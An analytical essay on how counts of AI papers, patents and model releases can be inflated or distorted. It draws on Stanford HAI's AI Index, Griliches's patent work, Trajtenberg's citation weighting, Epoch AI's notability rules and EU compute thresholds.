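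Weighting papers by venue discourages some splitting. If a paper in a leading journal earned three points and one in an ordinary journal earned one, an author who cut a strong paper into two ordinary ones would lose a point. But cutting an ordinary paper into two ordinary ones would still double the points. Sharing credit does not discourage splitting, because both halves usually have the same authors. It does remove the incentive to add institutions to a paper so that each can claim it whole.

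Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, compared Norway and Australia and argued that the Norwegian model performs better. Van den Besselaar and Sandström replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* that the article's own evidence contradicts this. Even if the difference were undisputed, nobody could say what caused it, because Norway's system differed from Australia's in its weights, its credit rule and the share of money involved.

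### China's share of AI papers

The AI figures have a database problem much like Australia's. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives China 23.2% of the world's AI publications in 2023, and the following year's edition gives it 17.8% for 2024. Over the same year, the share with no known country rose from 20.7% to 39.3%, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the coverage of the underlying records. Among publications with a known country, China's share was about 29.3% in both years.

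| | 2023, as published | 2024, as published | 2023, known countries only | 2024, known countries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| Rest of the world | 22.5% | 17.1% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.7% | 39.3% | | |

After excluding 20.65% of the total in 2023 and 39.25% in 2024, China's share is 29.2% in both years (23.2 ÷ 79.35 and 17.76 ÷ 60.75). The American share rises slightly on the same basis, although it falls by a fifth in the unadjusted figures.

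The recalculation assumes that papers with no recorded country come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which the table does not prove. China's true share for 2024 could be anywhere from 17.8%, if none of the unknown papers were Chinese, to 57%, if all were. If Chinese authors wrote a fifth of them, the share would be 25.6%, and if they wrote two fifths, 33.5%. Every other region's share of the known papers also barely moved, which supports the assumption because it is what one would expect if country data went missing more or less at random. But the papers without a country in 2023 drew only 7.5% of citations, so they were not typical. Still, a steady Chinese share is far more likely than a sudden fall.

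Other figures from the same records also jumped. In one year, the university share of Chinese AI papers fell from 84.5% to 54.7%, and the share from government institutions rose from 7.0% to 25.1%. Research systems do not change that fast, so the change is almost certainly in the records.

The percentages are labeled as shares of publications, but they are also shares of credits. A joint paper receives several credits in this tally, yet the shares add up to exactly 100, so the denominator must be the number of credits. A paper with no known country can receive only one credit, so such papers make up more than 39% of all papers. If the average paper with a known country had 1.25 countries, the figure would be about 45%.

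Before assigning papers to countries, Stanford HAI decides which ones are about AI. It starts from OpenAlex, an open database of over 260 million publications, and keeps only the English-language ones that OpenAlex files under computer science. A program called the CSO Classifier then compares each title and abstract with a list of about 15,000 research topics, of which 2,369 concern AI. It looks first for direct mentions of a topic, then for words with related meanings, and finally discards outlier topics and adds broader ones. This method yields about 102,000 AI papers in 2013, 242,000 in 2023 and 258,000 in 2024.

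The count leaves out a hospital's paper on reading scans with a neural network if OpenAlex classifies it as medicine. Stanford HAI acknowledges a possible undercount for this reason. The undercount probably grows as AI spreads into other sciences, so the total may understate growth most when AI is having the widest effect. Each paper counts towards the year of its most recent version, so a 2023 preprint that a journal publishes in 2024 counts towards 2024.

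### Cheaper papers and missing papers

Language models have made papers cheaper to write. This makes paper counts less reliable, and neither credit rule can fix the problem. In the earlier model of inflation, if language models cut the cost of an empty paper to a third, the number of empty papers triples. At Australia's 2002 rate of AU$3,307 an article, a university could probably now profit from very minor work. Experiments and peer review still cost as much as before, so the effect should be strongest for papers that need little of either.

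Many of the extra papers will report real research. A researcher with good results and poor English may now publish work that would otherwise have gone unpublished. That is a benefit, but it makes paper counts less comparable with earlier years, because the number of papers per discovery has changed. It can also affect countries differently. Stanford's tally includes only English-language papers, so a team that used to publish in Chinese adds to China's total by switching to English, even if it does no more research than before.

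Fractional counting may make the problem worse, because journals do not generally list software as an author. A researcher who once wrote papers with two junior colleagues, and now uses a language model to do their share of the work, receives full credit for each paper instead of a third. The adjusted publication rate that Fanelli and Larivière found to be stable could then rise sharply for reasons unrelated to better science or cheating. Their data end in 2013, before researchers could use language models in this way.

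Stanford's count of AI papers had not surged by the end of 2024. It grew by 19.7% in 2023 and 6.3% in 2024, although the newest year in such a database is usually incomplete. About 62,500 of the 2024 papers were in repositories, where researchers post work without formal peer review. An increase in papers with little substance would probably appear there first.

Companies lower the count by not publishing some of their work. Of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers, companies alone wrote 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022, 7 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. Joint papers between companies and universities also fell, from 35 in 2022 to 25 in 2023. Stanford HAI notes that many industrial laboratories now publish less often or disclose less when they do. Companies also build the great majority of notable models, so paper counts cover less and less of the work of the organisations doing most to advance capability.

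Companies' share of all AI papers rose from 7.1% to 11.5% between 2023 and 2024, which seems to contradict the decline among the most-cited papers. The decline is the better evidence, even though it rests on small numbers, because Stanford HAI checked the affiliations on the most-cited papers separately. The rise comes from the same records in which universities' share suddenly fell so much.

### Papers and the five tests

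The count of all AI papers does badly on the five tests of resistance to inflation. The list of the 100 most-cited papers does better, mostly because its length is fixed.

| Test | All AI papers | The 100 most-cited |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an empty unit | Low, and falling with language models | High, since a paper needs enough citations to push another off the list |
| Splitting | Two halves count as two | Each half needs a place of its own, and the halves may divide the citations |
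| Number of attempts | A rejected paper leaves no trace, and its authors can send it elsewhere | Countries and laboratories that write more papers get more chances |
| Who admits | Editors and reviewers for journals, light checks for repositories, then a classifier | Other researchers, through their citations, then a review by Stanford HAI |
| Repeating the count | Open database and public classifier, but the records change | Stanford HAI publishes the list, but citations keep accumulating |

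Published counts of AI papers are not always consistent. Between one edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index and the next, the number of American papers among the 100 most-cited of 2022 changed from 59 to 58, a harmless difference. The 2026 edition has a larger discrepancy. Its text puts journals at 62.8% of AI papers, but its chart shows 124,000 journal papers out of about 258,000, or 48%. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because Stanford HAI prints both numbers.

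## Counting patents

Griliches (1998), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, a survey first published in 1990, thought the standard for getting a patent was probably not very different from the standard for publishing a journal article in most fields. Patent counts still ought to be harder to inflate than paper counts, because an applicant pays fees, usually hires a lawyer, and has to persuade a government examiner that the invention is new and useful.

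### Applications, grants, claims and families

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited period, in return for publishing a description of it. An application is a request for a patent, and a grant is the patent office's approval of that request. Each patent contains one or more claims, which are numbered statements of what it protects. An inventor who wants protection in several countries generally has to apply in each of them, and the patents on that one invention make up a family.

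Suppose that in the 1980s a company invents a camera sensor with six new features. It files one application with six claims in the United States and another with the same claims in Germany. Japan allowed only one claim per patent at the time, so the company files six applications there. The American office approves its application, the Japanese office approves five of the six, and the German office rejects the application it received.

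| Unit | United States | Japan | Germany | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| Grants | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Granted claims | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Families | | | | 1 |

British and Canadian law let Thomas Edison protect his whole quadruplex telegraph system in one patent, while American law made him patent the components separately, according to *On the Abuse of Patents as Economic Indicators* (1998), an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics*.

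Counts of grants also depend on how strict the examiners are. Griliches reports that offices approved over 90% of applications in France until the mid-1970s, about 80% in Britain, about 65% in the United States and only 35% in Germany. A hundred equally good applications would have produced more than 90 patents in France and 35 in Germany. German patents were worth more on average. One set of estimates puts the value of a patent right at about $17,000 per grant in Germany, against $7,000 per application in France and Britain. If the refused German applications were worth nothing, the German average was about $6,000 per application. The inventions were probably of similar value, with the examiners accounting for most of the difference.

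### The patent office's budget

American patent grants peaked around 1970 and then fell for most of the decade. Some observers concluded that the country had lost its inventive edge, or that the world was running out of things to invent. Griliches tested this by calculating how many patents an office with unchanging habits would have granted:

grants(*t*) = 0.65 × [0.10 *A*(*t*−1) + 0.61 *A*(*t*−2) + 0.25 *A*(*t*−3) + 0.04 *A*(*t*−4)]

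where *A* is the number of applications in a year. The weights in the bracket add up to one, so with a steady 100,000 applications a year this office grants 65,000 patents every year, most of them two years after filing. Total applications barely fell in the 1970s, and the calculated line is essentially flat. The actual number fell because the real office had fewer examiners, and in 1979 it had no money to print the patents it had approved. Between 1925 and 1987, a 10% drop in examiners went with a drop of about 9% in grants.

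The office's budget does not explain the whole decline, because applications by American residents also fell, by 11% between their peak around 1970 and their low point around 1980. But the headline decline was, in Griliches's words, "nothing more than a bureaucratic mirage". Conversely, if a government hires more examiners to clear a backlog of AI applications, the number of AI patents rises without any extra inventing.

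### When a few patents hold most of the value

A count of patents treats them all as equal, but their value varies enormously. In 1957 researchers surveyed the owners of a random 2% of US patents issued in 1938, 1948 and 1952. Among patents that were in use and had made money, the average gain was $577,000 and the median only about $25,000. When Griliches added the patents that had earned nothing, lost money or not yet found a use, the average fell to about $112,000 and the median to zero or below. European data on patent renewals, which owners pay for, suggest that 5 to 10% of patents hold half of the total value.

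Ten patents might be worth $90,000, $40,000, $20,000, $10,000, $8,000, $5,000, $3,000, $2,000, $1,000 and $1,000, so that the best one accounts for half of the $180,000 total. If one company owns the $90,000 patent and one of the $1,000 patents, and a rival owns the other eight, the rival has four times as many patents, but they are worth slightly less in total ($89,000 against $91,000). If any one patent lapses, the overall count falls by 10%, but the total value falls by between 0.6% and 50%, depending on the patent.

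Griliches also worked out how much of the variation in value a count can capture. Suppose the number of patents a firm gets each year varies randomly around an average of λ (a Poisson distribution), and the value of each patent is an independent draw from a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance of the firm's total value is λ(μ² + σ²), of which λμ² comes from the number of patents. The count therefore captures a share equal to

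1 ÷ (1 + (σ/μ)²)

Estimates of σ/μ range from 2 to 3.6, so the share falls between 20% and 7%. Since λ cancels out, yearly changes in a giant company's patent count are no more informative than those in a small company's.

Comparisons between very different totals are safer. On the same assumptions, with σ/μ at 3.6, chance makes the value of 13 patents uncertain by about its own expected size, but the value of 10,000 patents by less than 4%. Chance therefore hardly matters in national totals, where the risk is that the average patent is worth more in one country than in another. However, one economist who fitted a curve to the 1957 survey data got a distribution so skewed that it has no finite average. If that distribution is right, chance still matters in large totals.

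*Patents and R&D at the Firm Level* (Pakes and Griliches, 1984) covers 121 American firms from 1968 to 1975. Across firms in the same industry, differences in research spending accounted for about 85% of the variation in patents. For a single firm over time, they accounted for only 20 to 25%. Patent counts are therefore a good guide to which firms spend more on research, but a poor guide to how one firm's research changes from year to year.

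### The case for giving up on patent counts

*On the Abuse of Patents as Economic Indicators* is the most thorough critique of these statistics, and its strongest evidence concerns inventions that are never patented. In one study of a house-building technology, only 5 of 34 innovations were patented or might have been. In a European survey, 54% of pharmaceutical firms tried to patent more than four fifths of their new products, while hardly any basic metals firms patented at all. Only 7% of all firms surveyed frequently patented new processes, because competitors cannot easily see what happens inside a factory.

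Companies also build up hundreds of patents for defence, either as a fence around a product or to bargain with when a rival accuses them of infringement. *On the Abuse of Patents as Economic Indicators* quotes an account in which the accused firm sends back "a pound or two" of its own patents and suggests that the accuser is probably the infringer. The two firms then license each other's patents. A larger portfolio presumably helps in such disputes, so companies have a reason to pad theirs even if nobody uses patent counts as an indicator.

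Defenders of patent data can answer part of this. In the 1957 survey, more than 55% of the owners who replied had used the patent commercially. Even if none of the owners who did not reply had used theirs, the figure would be about 41%. A later survey of 100 American firms found that they applied for patents on 66 to 87% of their patentable inventions, though the sceptics object that "patentable" is a matter of opinion. No other record of invention covers so many fields over so long a period. *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics* (Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho, 2021) found about 1,800 journal articles that cited Griliches's survey between 1990 and 2019. Much of this research uses what the patent documents contain, such as the inventor's address, the field of technology and the earlier patents cited, though its popularity does not make patents a good measure.

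The defence is much stronger for reading patents as documents than for counting them. Comparisons within one industry and one country are also fairly defensible, but comparisons across industries, or between companies that patent and companies that keep secrets, are not. Measuring AI progress involves both of these weaker comparisons.

### Japan's larger patents

Before 1988, a Japanese patent could hold only one claim, which made it hard to protect both the parts and the whole of an invention, according to *Reform of Patent System in Japan and Challenges*. A reform that year let applicants put several claims in one patent. Sakakibara and Branstetter, in *Do stronger patents induce more innovation*, interviewed practitioners and read professional guides for patent agents, and concluded that the reform had significantly widened what a patent covered. They then studied 307 Japanese firms, using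 both Japanese and American patent data, and found no increase in research spending or innovative output that they could plausibly attribute to the reform.

Patents therefore grew larger without any increase in innovation. A company with 600 claims would have needed 600 patents under the old rule. If it now puts three claims in each patent, it needs 200, so its patent count falls by two thirds even though its research has not changed.

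The size of the unit can also determine which country leads. In 1990 applicants filed about 380,000 patents in Japan and 160,000 in the United States. If the average American application contained more than about 2.4 times as many claims as the average Japanese one, a count of claims would put the United States first. That is plausible because the reform was recent and old filing habits may have persisted. But claim counts are easier to inflate than patent counts, because once a patent has one broad claim, a lawyer can add ten narrower versions of it with little effort.

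### Weighting by citations

Patents cite earlier patents, so a researcher can weight each patent by the citations it receives without asking its owner what it earned. Examiners add many of these citations. Griliches thought this made patent citations more objective than citations in papers, though less useful for tracing who influenced whom.

Trajtenberg (1990), in *A Penny for Your Quotes*, tested citation-weighted patent counts on computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce cross-sectional images of the body. He searched a database for every American CT patent from the field's start in 1971 to 1986 and dropped 45 of the 501 results after reading their abstracts. Each of the remaining 456 patents counted as one, plus one for every later CT patent that cited it.

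| Year of application | Patents | Patents weighted by citations | Average citations | Share with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 1 | 73 | 72.0 | 0% |
| 1974 | 21 | 199 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 1976 | 66 | 235 | 2.6 | 21% |
| 1977 | 115 | 260 | 1.3 | 45% |
| 1980 | 26 | 33 | 0.3 | 85% |

The weighting makes the middle of the field's inventive period 17 months earlier, moving it from late 1977 to mid-1976. To check which count was more accurate, Trajtenberg used a measure of value that did not come from patents. An earlier study had used sales of each brand of scanner to estimate how much the improvements were worth to society. The weighted count followed that value closely over time, while the plain count followed research spending in the same year.

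Older patents have had longer to collect citations, which could produce the same pattern by itself. Trajtenberg therefore calculated how citations would have been spread if every patent had been equally important, and the real figures differed far too much for age to explain them. His result covers only one product over eleven years, but *Market Value and Patent Citations*, by Hall, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, supports it with thirty years of data on over 4,800 American manufacturing firms. Citation-weighted patents tracked the firms' stock market value better than plain counts did, mainly because investors put a high value on firms with very highly cited patents.

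Stanford HAI warns that researchers have since questioned how closely patent citations track technological impact. Among patents owned by licensing companies, those with more citations generally earn more, but over part of the range revenue falls as citations rise.

Citation weights can also reward splitting. Suppose a company divides one invention into five patents, files them one after another, and cites all the earlier ones each time. The patents receive 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 citations from one another, so the invention counts as 15 under Trajtenberg's formula, compared with 1 for a single uncited patent. Excluding citations between patents with the same owner removes these citations, as long as the counter can tell which subsidiaries belong to the same company. This is difficult because patent records list whichever subsidiary holds the patent.

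### Paying for patents in China

Chinese local governments subsidised patent filings for years. Fees are supposed to discourage worthless applications, but a subsidy can cancel out the fees. If a patent costs $2,000 to obtain and a city pays $2,500 for each one, an inventor makes $500 from one broad patent and $1,500 by splitting it into three narrow ones.

The share of AI patents that are uncited is 44% for China and 19% for the United States, but it is also 44% for the rest of the world, 42% for South Korea, 35% for Europe and 32% for Japan. China is close to normal and the United States is the exception, so the gap between them is weak evidence that many applicants did something like this. Stanford HAI also finds that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American patents far less. Part of the American advantage may therefore come from how freely American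 applicants and examiners cite.

Counting only patents with at least one citation would not change the ranking either. If each country's 2024 patents are eventually cited at the same rate as its earlier ones, China would have about 55,000 cited patents and the United States about 13,000. China's lead would shrink from roughly six to one to roughly four to one.

China's national plan for 2021 to 2025 replaced its target for all invention patents with one for "high-value" patents. The category includes patents in industries that the government considers strategic, patents with a counterpart abroad, and patents that have stayed in force for more than ten years. An applicant may be able to get a patent classed as strategic with a little rewording. Keeping a patent in force for ten years requires renewal fees, which a local government could pay as it paid filing fees. A foreign counterpart is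 the hardest condition to fake, particularly where a foreign examiner has to approve it. If strategic patents increase but patents with foreign counterparts do not, relabelling is the likely reason.

### What makes a patent an AI patent

The number of AI patents granted worldwide rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, an average of about 29% a year, but it grew only 8.2% in the last year. Stanford HAI describes three examples: a system that shares out computing resources between services, a program that maps natural hazards, and a headset that corrects the view from its cameras. All three use machine learning, but none is a new way of building an AI model. Denmark's AI patents are mostly about energy and wind power.

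Broad definitions of an AI patent can be reasonable, but where to draw the boundary is a choice. Imagine 1,000 patents, of which 100 describe new learning methods, 300 depend on a trained model, and 600 mention machine learning in passing. The number of AI patents is 100, 400 or 1,000, depending on the definition. If only the passing mentions double the next year, the strictest definition shows no growth and the loosest shows 60%. Patent lawyers using the term more often would be enough to cause that increase.

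Sorting patents into subjects has produced misleading counts before. In the 1970s, the US Patent Office matched its technical categories to industries and counted each category's patents in every industry where the category might belong. This made Japan appear to be inventing rapidly in aircraft, although it had hardly any aircraft industry. Griliches explains that nearly all of these patents were for car engines, and the "engines" category counted towards both cars and aircraft.

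Trajtenberg could avoid such errors because he had only 501 abstracts to read, about 9% of which did not belong. The economist F. M. Scherer once reviewed some 15,000 and was left "bleary-eyed". There were nearly nine times that many AI patents in 2024 alone, so software has to do most of the sorting.

Published patent counts also contain small inconsistencies. Stanford HAI's regional figures add up to about 131,990, some 870 more than its world total, probably because some patents are counted in two places. It reports 15,290 patents for the United States in its text but 15,920 in its chart. The chart is probably right, because it agrees with the figure for patents per person. Luxembourg ranks second in the world in patents per person, with 12.3 AI patents per 100,000 inhabitants, but this amounts to only about 80 patents.

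### Patents and frontier models

Patent counts are a poor guide to which countries build the most capable AI systems. China received about 3,300 AI patents in 2024 for each notable model it produced in 2025, while the United States received about 320. South Korea has the most AI patents per person, and it produced five notable models.

A patent requires publication, and the leading companies are publishing less. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the sizes of several of their largest models. A company that hides its training methods from rivals is unlikely to describe them in a patent. Much of what makes a model good may also be practical know-how about data and training, which is hard to write down as a patent claim. Engineering firms told researchers in the 1970s that this kind of know-how protected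 them better than their patents did.

Patents also lag behind the work they describe. In Griliches's formula, most grants come two years after the application, so a patent granted in 2024 typically describes work from 2022 or earlier. By the time a patent is granted, the company may have replaced the model it covers several times. Counts of AI patents make more sense as a rough sign of how widely companies are building AI into products such as headsets and wind turbines.

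### Patents and the five tests

Weighting improves patents on one of the five tests of resistance to inflation and makes them slightly worse on another.

| Test | Plain count of AI patents | AI patents weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an empty unit | Fees and legal work, unless a government pays them | The same, and an uncited patent still adds one |
| Splitting | Several narrow patents count as several | The same, and the pieces can cite one another |
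| Number of attempts | Refused applications drop out, so more filing brings more grants | More filing also brings more chances of a highly cited patent |
| Who admits | Government examiners, whose strictness varies, then a classifier for AI | Also later applicants and examiners, through their citations |
| Repeating the count | Public documents, but the definition of AI varies | The same, and the total rises as new citations arrive |

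Patents that owners keep renewing would be a stronger unit. In Europe, owners have to pay a yearly fee that rises with the patent's age, and about half of patents lapse within ten years. Only about 10% last the full term. In the United States, 16% of patents lapsed when the first renewal fee, $450 for a company, came due. Owners have little reason to keep paying for a patent that is worth nothing to them, so a count of patents still in force after ten years leaves out many of the worthless ones. But such a count takes ten years to collect, so one made in 2026 would cover inventions from 2016 at the latest, before any of today's leading AI models existed.

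## Counting model releases

No authority decides what counts as a separate AI model, so a count of releases depends heavily on how companies name their products. On 14 April 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which Willison (2025) described in *GPT-4.1* as three new models. They accept the same length of input and have the same training data cutoff date, so counting them as one model in three sizes would be just as reasonable.

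### What counts as one model

A developer first pre-trains a language model on a vast amount of text to build general abilities, then trains it further to follow instructions or write better code. The developer can continue this later training for months and release each result. It can also make smaller versions by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Customers may fine-tune a published model by training it a little further on their own data. Every step produces a different set of parameters, and nothing in the process marks the point where a new model begins.

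When a model family includes several sizes, or several stages of the same training, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, which sets out this rule, also allows other versions that are notable in their own right. An older manual, the *Epoch Database Guide*, describes a column for excluding a family's smaller models from statistics so that one design is not counted several times.

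Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 139 releases by 11 leading developers in 2025. They recorded each model size separately and then merged the sizes, because developers differ so much in how many they publish. But they kept major variations such as Pro and Flash separate if the developer made separate performance claims for them. Whether a model counts as a size or a variation can depend on its name. Flash is Google's name for its small, fast Gemini models, so a Flash model can count as a separate release. If Google named the same model by its number of parameters, it might be merged with the other sizes in its family.

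The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has duties under the EU's AI Act. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run. It counts the result as the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release.

Suppose a company pre-trains one model, distills two smaller ones from it, and publishes all three sizes in January as version 4.0. In April it trains the largest further and publishes version 4.1 with new benchmark results. In June a hospital supplier fine-tunes version 4.0 on medical notes and publishes its own copy.

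| Counting rule | Models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every published version | 5 | Three sizes of 4.0, then 4.1, then the hospital copy |
| Baack and colleagues | 2 | Sizes merge, 4.1 has its own claims, and the supplier is not one of their 11 developers |
| Epoch AI | 1 or 2 | Version 4.1 used the most compute, but 4.0 may be notable too |
| European Commission | 1 | One pre-training run, and the hospital copy changed too little |

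A European Commission rule makes an outside company the provider of a modified model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the outsider has to add more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while the original developer could add ten times as much and still have the same model. If the outsider cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the bar is instead a third of a legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the most powerful class of models. In this example, secrecy about the original model's compute lowers the bar to a third of what it would have been. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the bar for now.

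Treating all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model makes sense for a law about documentation, because the developer's duties then continue for as long as it keeps changing the model. Counting models this way would be a poor indicator of progress, since a developer could improve a model for two years without adding to the count.

The date assigned to a release is also a choice. The *Epoch Database Guide* allows the date of publication, announcement or release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a limited set of trusted partners, at the US government's request, and launched it publicly on 9 July 2026. A gap like this hardly affects annual counts in summer, but in December it can move a model from one year's total to the next.

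### How a model becomes notable

Epoch AI includes a model in its database if it learns from data, somebody has trained it, and reliable documents show that it exists. By June 2026 the database held 3,545 models. Epoch marks a model as notable if it meets any of six criteria.

| Criterion | Bar | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Over 5,000 | Older models, and developers who publish papers |
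| Training cost | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is greater | Developers with large budgets |
| Use | Over one million monthly users | Companies that already have a large audience |
| State of the art | The best model of its time for a task of genuine interest | Developers who compete on many benchmarks |
| Historical significance | A significant advance, shown for example by textbooks or later notable models | Mostly older models |
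| Staff discretion | At least as notable as the others, in the staff's judgement | Unusual models that the staff know about |

A model usually qualifies as notable by leading on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark is recognised if it has either 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. New benchmarks therefore create new ways to qualify, even if the models are no better than before.

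Under the cost criterion, a model can count as notable without having any new abilities. If the most expensive model so far cost $500 million, a developer could produce such a model for a little over $5 million. A small update to an expensive model might qualify for much less, since the older manual combines the compute for pre-training and fine-tuning. Epoch's preference for one version per family is the main protection against this.

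Letting Epoch's staff use their discretion makes the list harder to reproduce, but it allows them to include a model that offers the best performance for its price even if it leads on no benchmark. It also prevents companies from calculating in advance whether their models will be included.

The written criteria are also inconsistent. *Inclusion* sets the citation threshold at 5,000, while the database's main page sets it at 1,000, as did the older manual, which has no cost criterion. The entries in Epoch AI's *Changelog* for June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025 do not mention a new citation threshold or cost criterion. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which rule produced a given year's total.

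### Two totals for 2024

Stanford HAI takes its yearly figures for notable models from Epoch's database, but each edition of its survey uses a new snapshot.

| Year of release | Stanford HAI, snapshot of 17 March 2025 | Stanford HAI, snapshot of 12 February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 | 49 | −1 |
| 2017 | 58 | 55 | −3 |
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −14 |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −4 |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
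| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +3 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +5 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +14 |
| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +37 |
| 2025 | | 95 | |

Comparing the newest count from each edition gives a rise from 61 to 95, or 56%, but within the 2026 edition the count falls from 98 to 95, or 3%.

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that China's count of notable models had doubled from 15 to 30 in a year. The 15 comes from the AI Index's 2025 edition and the 30 from its 2026 edition. According to the 2026 edition, releases fell in every major area in 2025, so its count for China in 2024 must be above 30. China's figure for 2024 therefore more than doubled between editions, and its releases fell in 2025 rather than doubling. The article also gives China 23.2% of publications and 69.7% of patents, which are the 2025 edition's figures for 2023.

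The 3% fall is not reliable either, because the newest year is always incomplete. Epoch adds the most prominent models within days, but less prominent ones can take months. The 2025 edition also showed a fall in its latest year, from 105 models to 61, and Stanford HAI suggested causes such as larger training runs and the growing complexity of the technology. In the newer snapshot, the same fall is from 119 to 98, less than half the size of the one Stanford HAI tried to explain.

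Comparing the two first counts, as the 56% does, would cancel the effect of the delay only if Epoch applied the same rule and searched equally hard both times. Both counts date from within three months of the end of the year, so they should then be about equally incomplete.

The revisions to older years suggest that it did not. Late discoveries can only raise a total, but the totals for every year from 2016 to 2020 fell, and 2018 lost 14 of its 51 models. Stanford HAI warns that these totals, which come from a breakdown by type of access, may not match its other figures. But its separate count by organisation also fell for Google, from 187 notable models for 2014–24 in the older edition to 179 in the newer one (191 for 2014–25, less 12 for 2025). Epoch must therefore have removed, reclassified or redated some models. A higher citation bar would remove older academic work, and a new cost criterion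 would add recent commercial models, which roughly matches the pattern in the table. Merging more model families could also explain the losses.

Epoch probably also searched harder. Stanford HAI reported 900 models in the whole database in 2025, about a quarter of its size in June 2026. The real change from 2024 to 2025 could be almost anywhere between a 3% fall and a 56% rise. A better comparison would count both years in one snapshot taken well after the later year ended.

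### Low, high and moving thresholds

Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, accepts uploads from anyone. Stanford HAI's quarterly figures add up to about 1.18 million new models there in 2025, or more than 12,000 for each notable model. New uploads include fine-tuned copies and copies that store the same parameters with fewer digits to save memory. In any week, the 200 most-downloaded models account for about half of all downloads. Similarly, few AI projects on GitHub have even ten stars.

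China's official count of 3,755 large models worldwide by July 2025 falls between these extremes. Eleven months later, Epoch's entire database was still smaller, even though it goes back to 1950 and includes many small models. The Chinese count must therefore include models that Epoch's searches miss, or split model families more finely. A total this large is some indication of how many organisations can train or adapt a model, but very little indication of how good the best models are.

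A threshold based on training compute does not depend on a model's popularity. Epoch calls a model "large-scale" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The first threshold is fixed and the second moves, but the difference is easy to miss because a chart of either count could be titled "number of large AI models".

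If ten laboratories each release one model a year and triple their compute every year, with each laboratory one year behind the next, one more laboratory crosses a fixed threshold each year. The yearly count of new models above it climbs from one to ten, although no laboratory has gained on another. Under the top-ten rule, the count stays at four a year after the first few years. The ten largest models are then the leader's newest, two models a third of that size, three a ninth and four a twenty-seventh, and each of these four sizes includes one new model.

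Regulators mostly use fixed thresholds. The European Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Stanford HAI reports that the training compute of notable models doubles about every five months. At that rate, it grows a hundredfold, from the first threshold to the second, in less than three years. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability and says its approach may change as the technology and the market develop.

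Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. Epoch labels an estimate "confident" if it is accurate within a factor of 3 and "speculative" if it is accurate within a factor of 30. If a speculative estimate is 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶.

### Google's faster schedule

Companies now release models so often that the pace of releases has become an indicator. In the first days of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together released five models (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect 'em all?*). Four had names that marked them as updates, such as Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3.

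Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's fourth Flash model in 106 days, according to Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*. The second model came about nine weeks after the first, and the next two followed at three-week intervals. Shao reports that Google had begun citing this pace as a sign of its strength in recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

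During those months Google's flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June launch. Google reportedly discarded several candidates because they improved too little on Flash. Its best available model ranked tenth on a widely watched index of AI performance. A count of releases gives Flash and Pro releases equal weight, although a Flash release takes far fewer resources because small models need less compute to modify and several teams can test changes at once.

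The Flash releases did bring some progress. On DeepSWE, which tests whether AI can make working changes to existing software, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both succeeded in about 74% of attempts, at an average cost of $2.36 a task for Gemini and $11.84 for Opus.

The number of models Google released in that period is also debatable. Shao counts four, the main Flash models. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) adds 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber, which were released alongside 3.6 Flash in July. A cybersecurity version of 3.8 Flash brings the total to seven. Under the Commission's rule, the total could be as low as one if all seven come from the same pre-training run.

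In November, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis titled its report on another new model *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Google also offers a separate version of Neon for cybersecurity, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, so anyone counting releases again has to decide whether to count one model or two.

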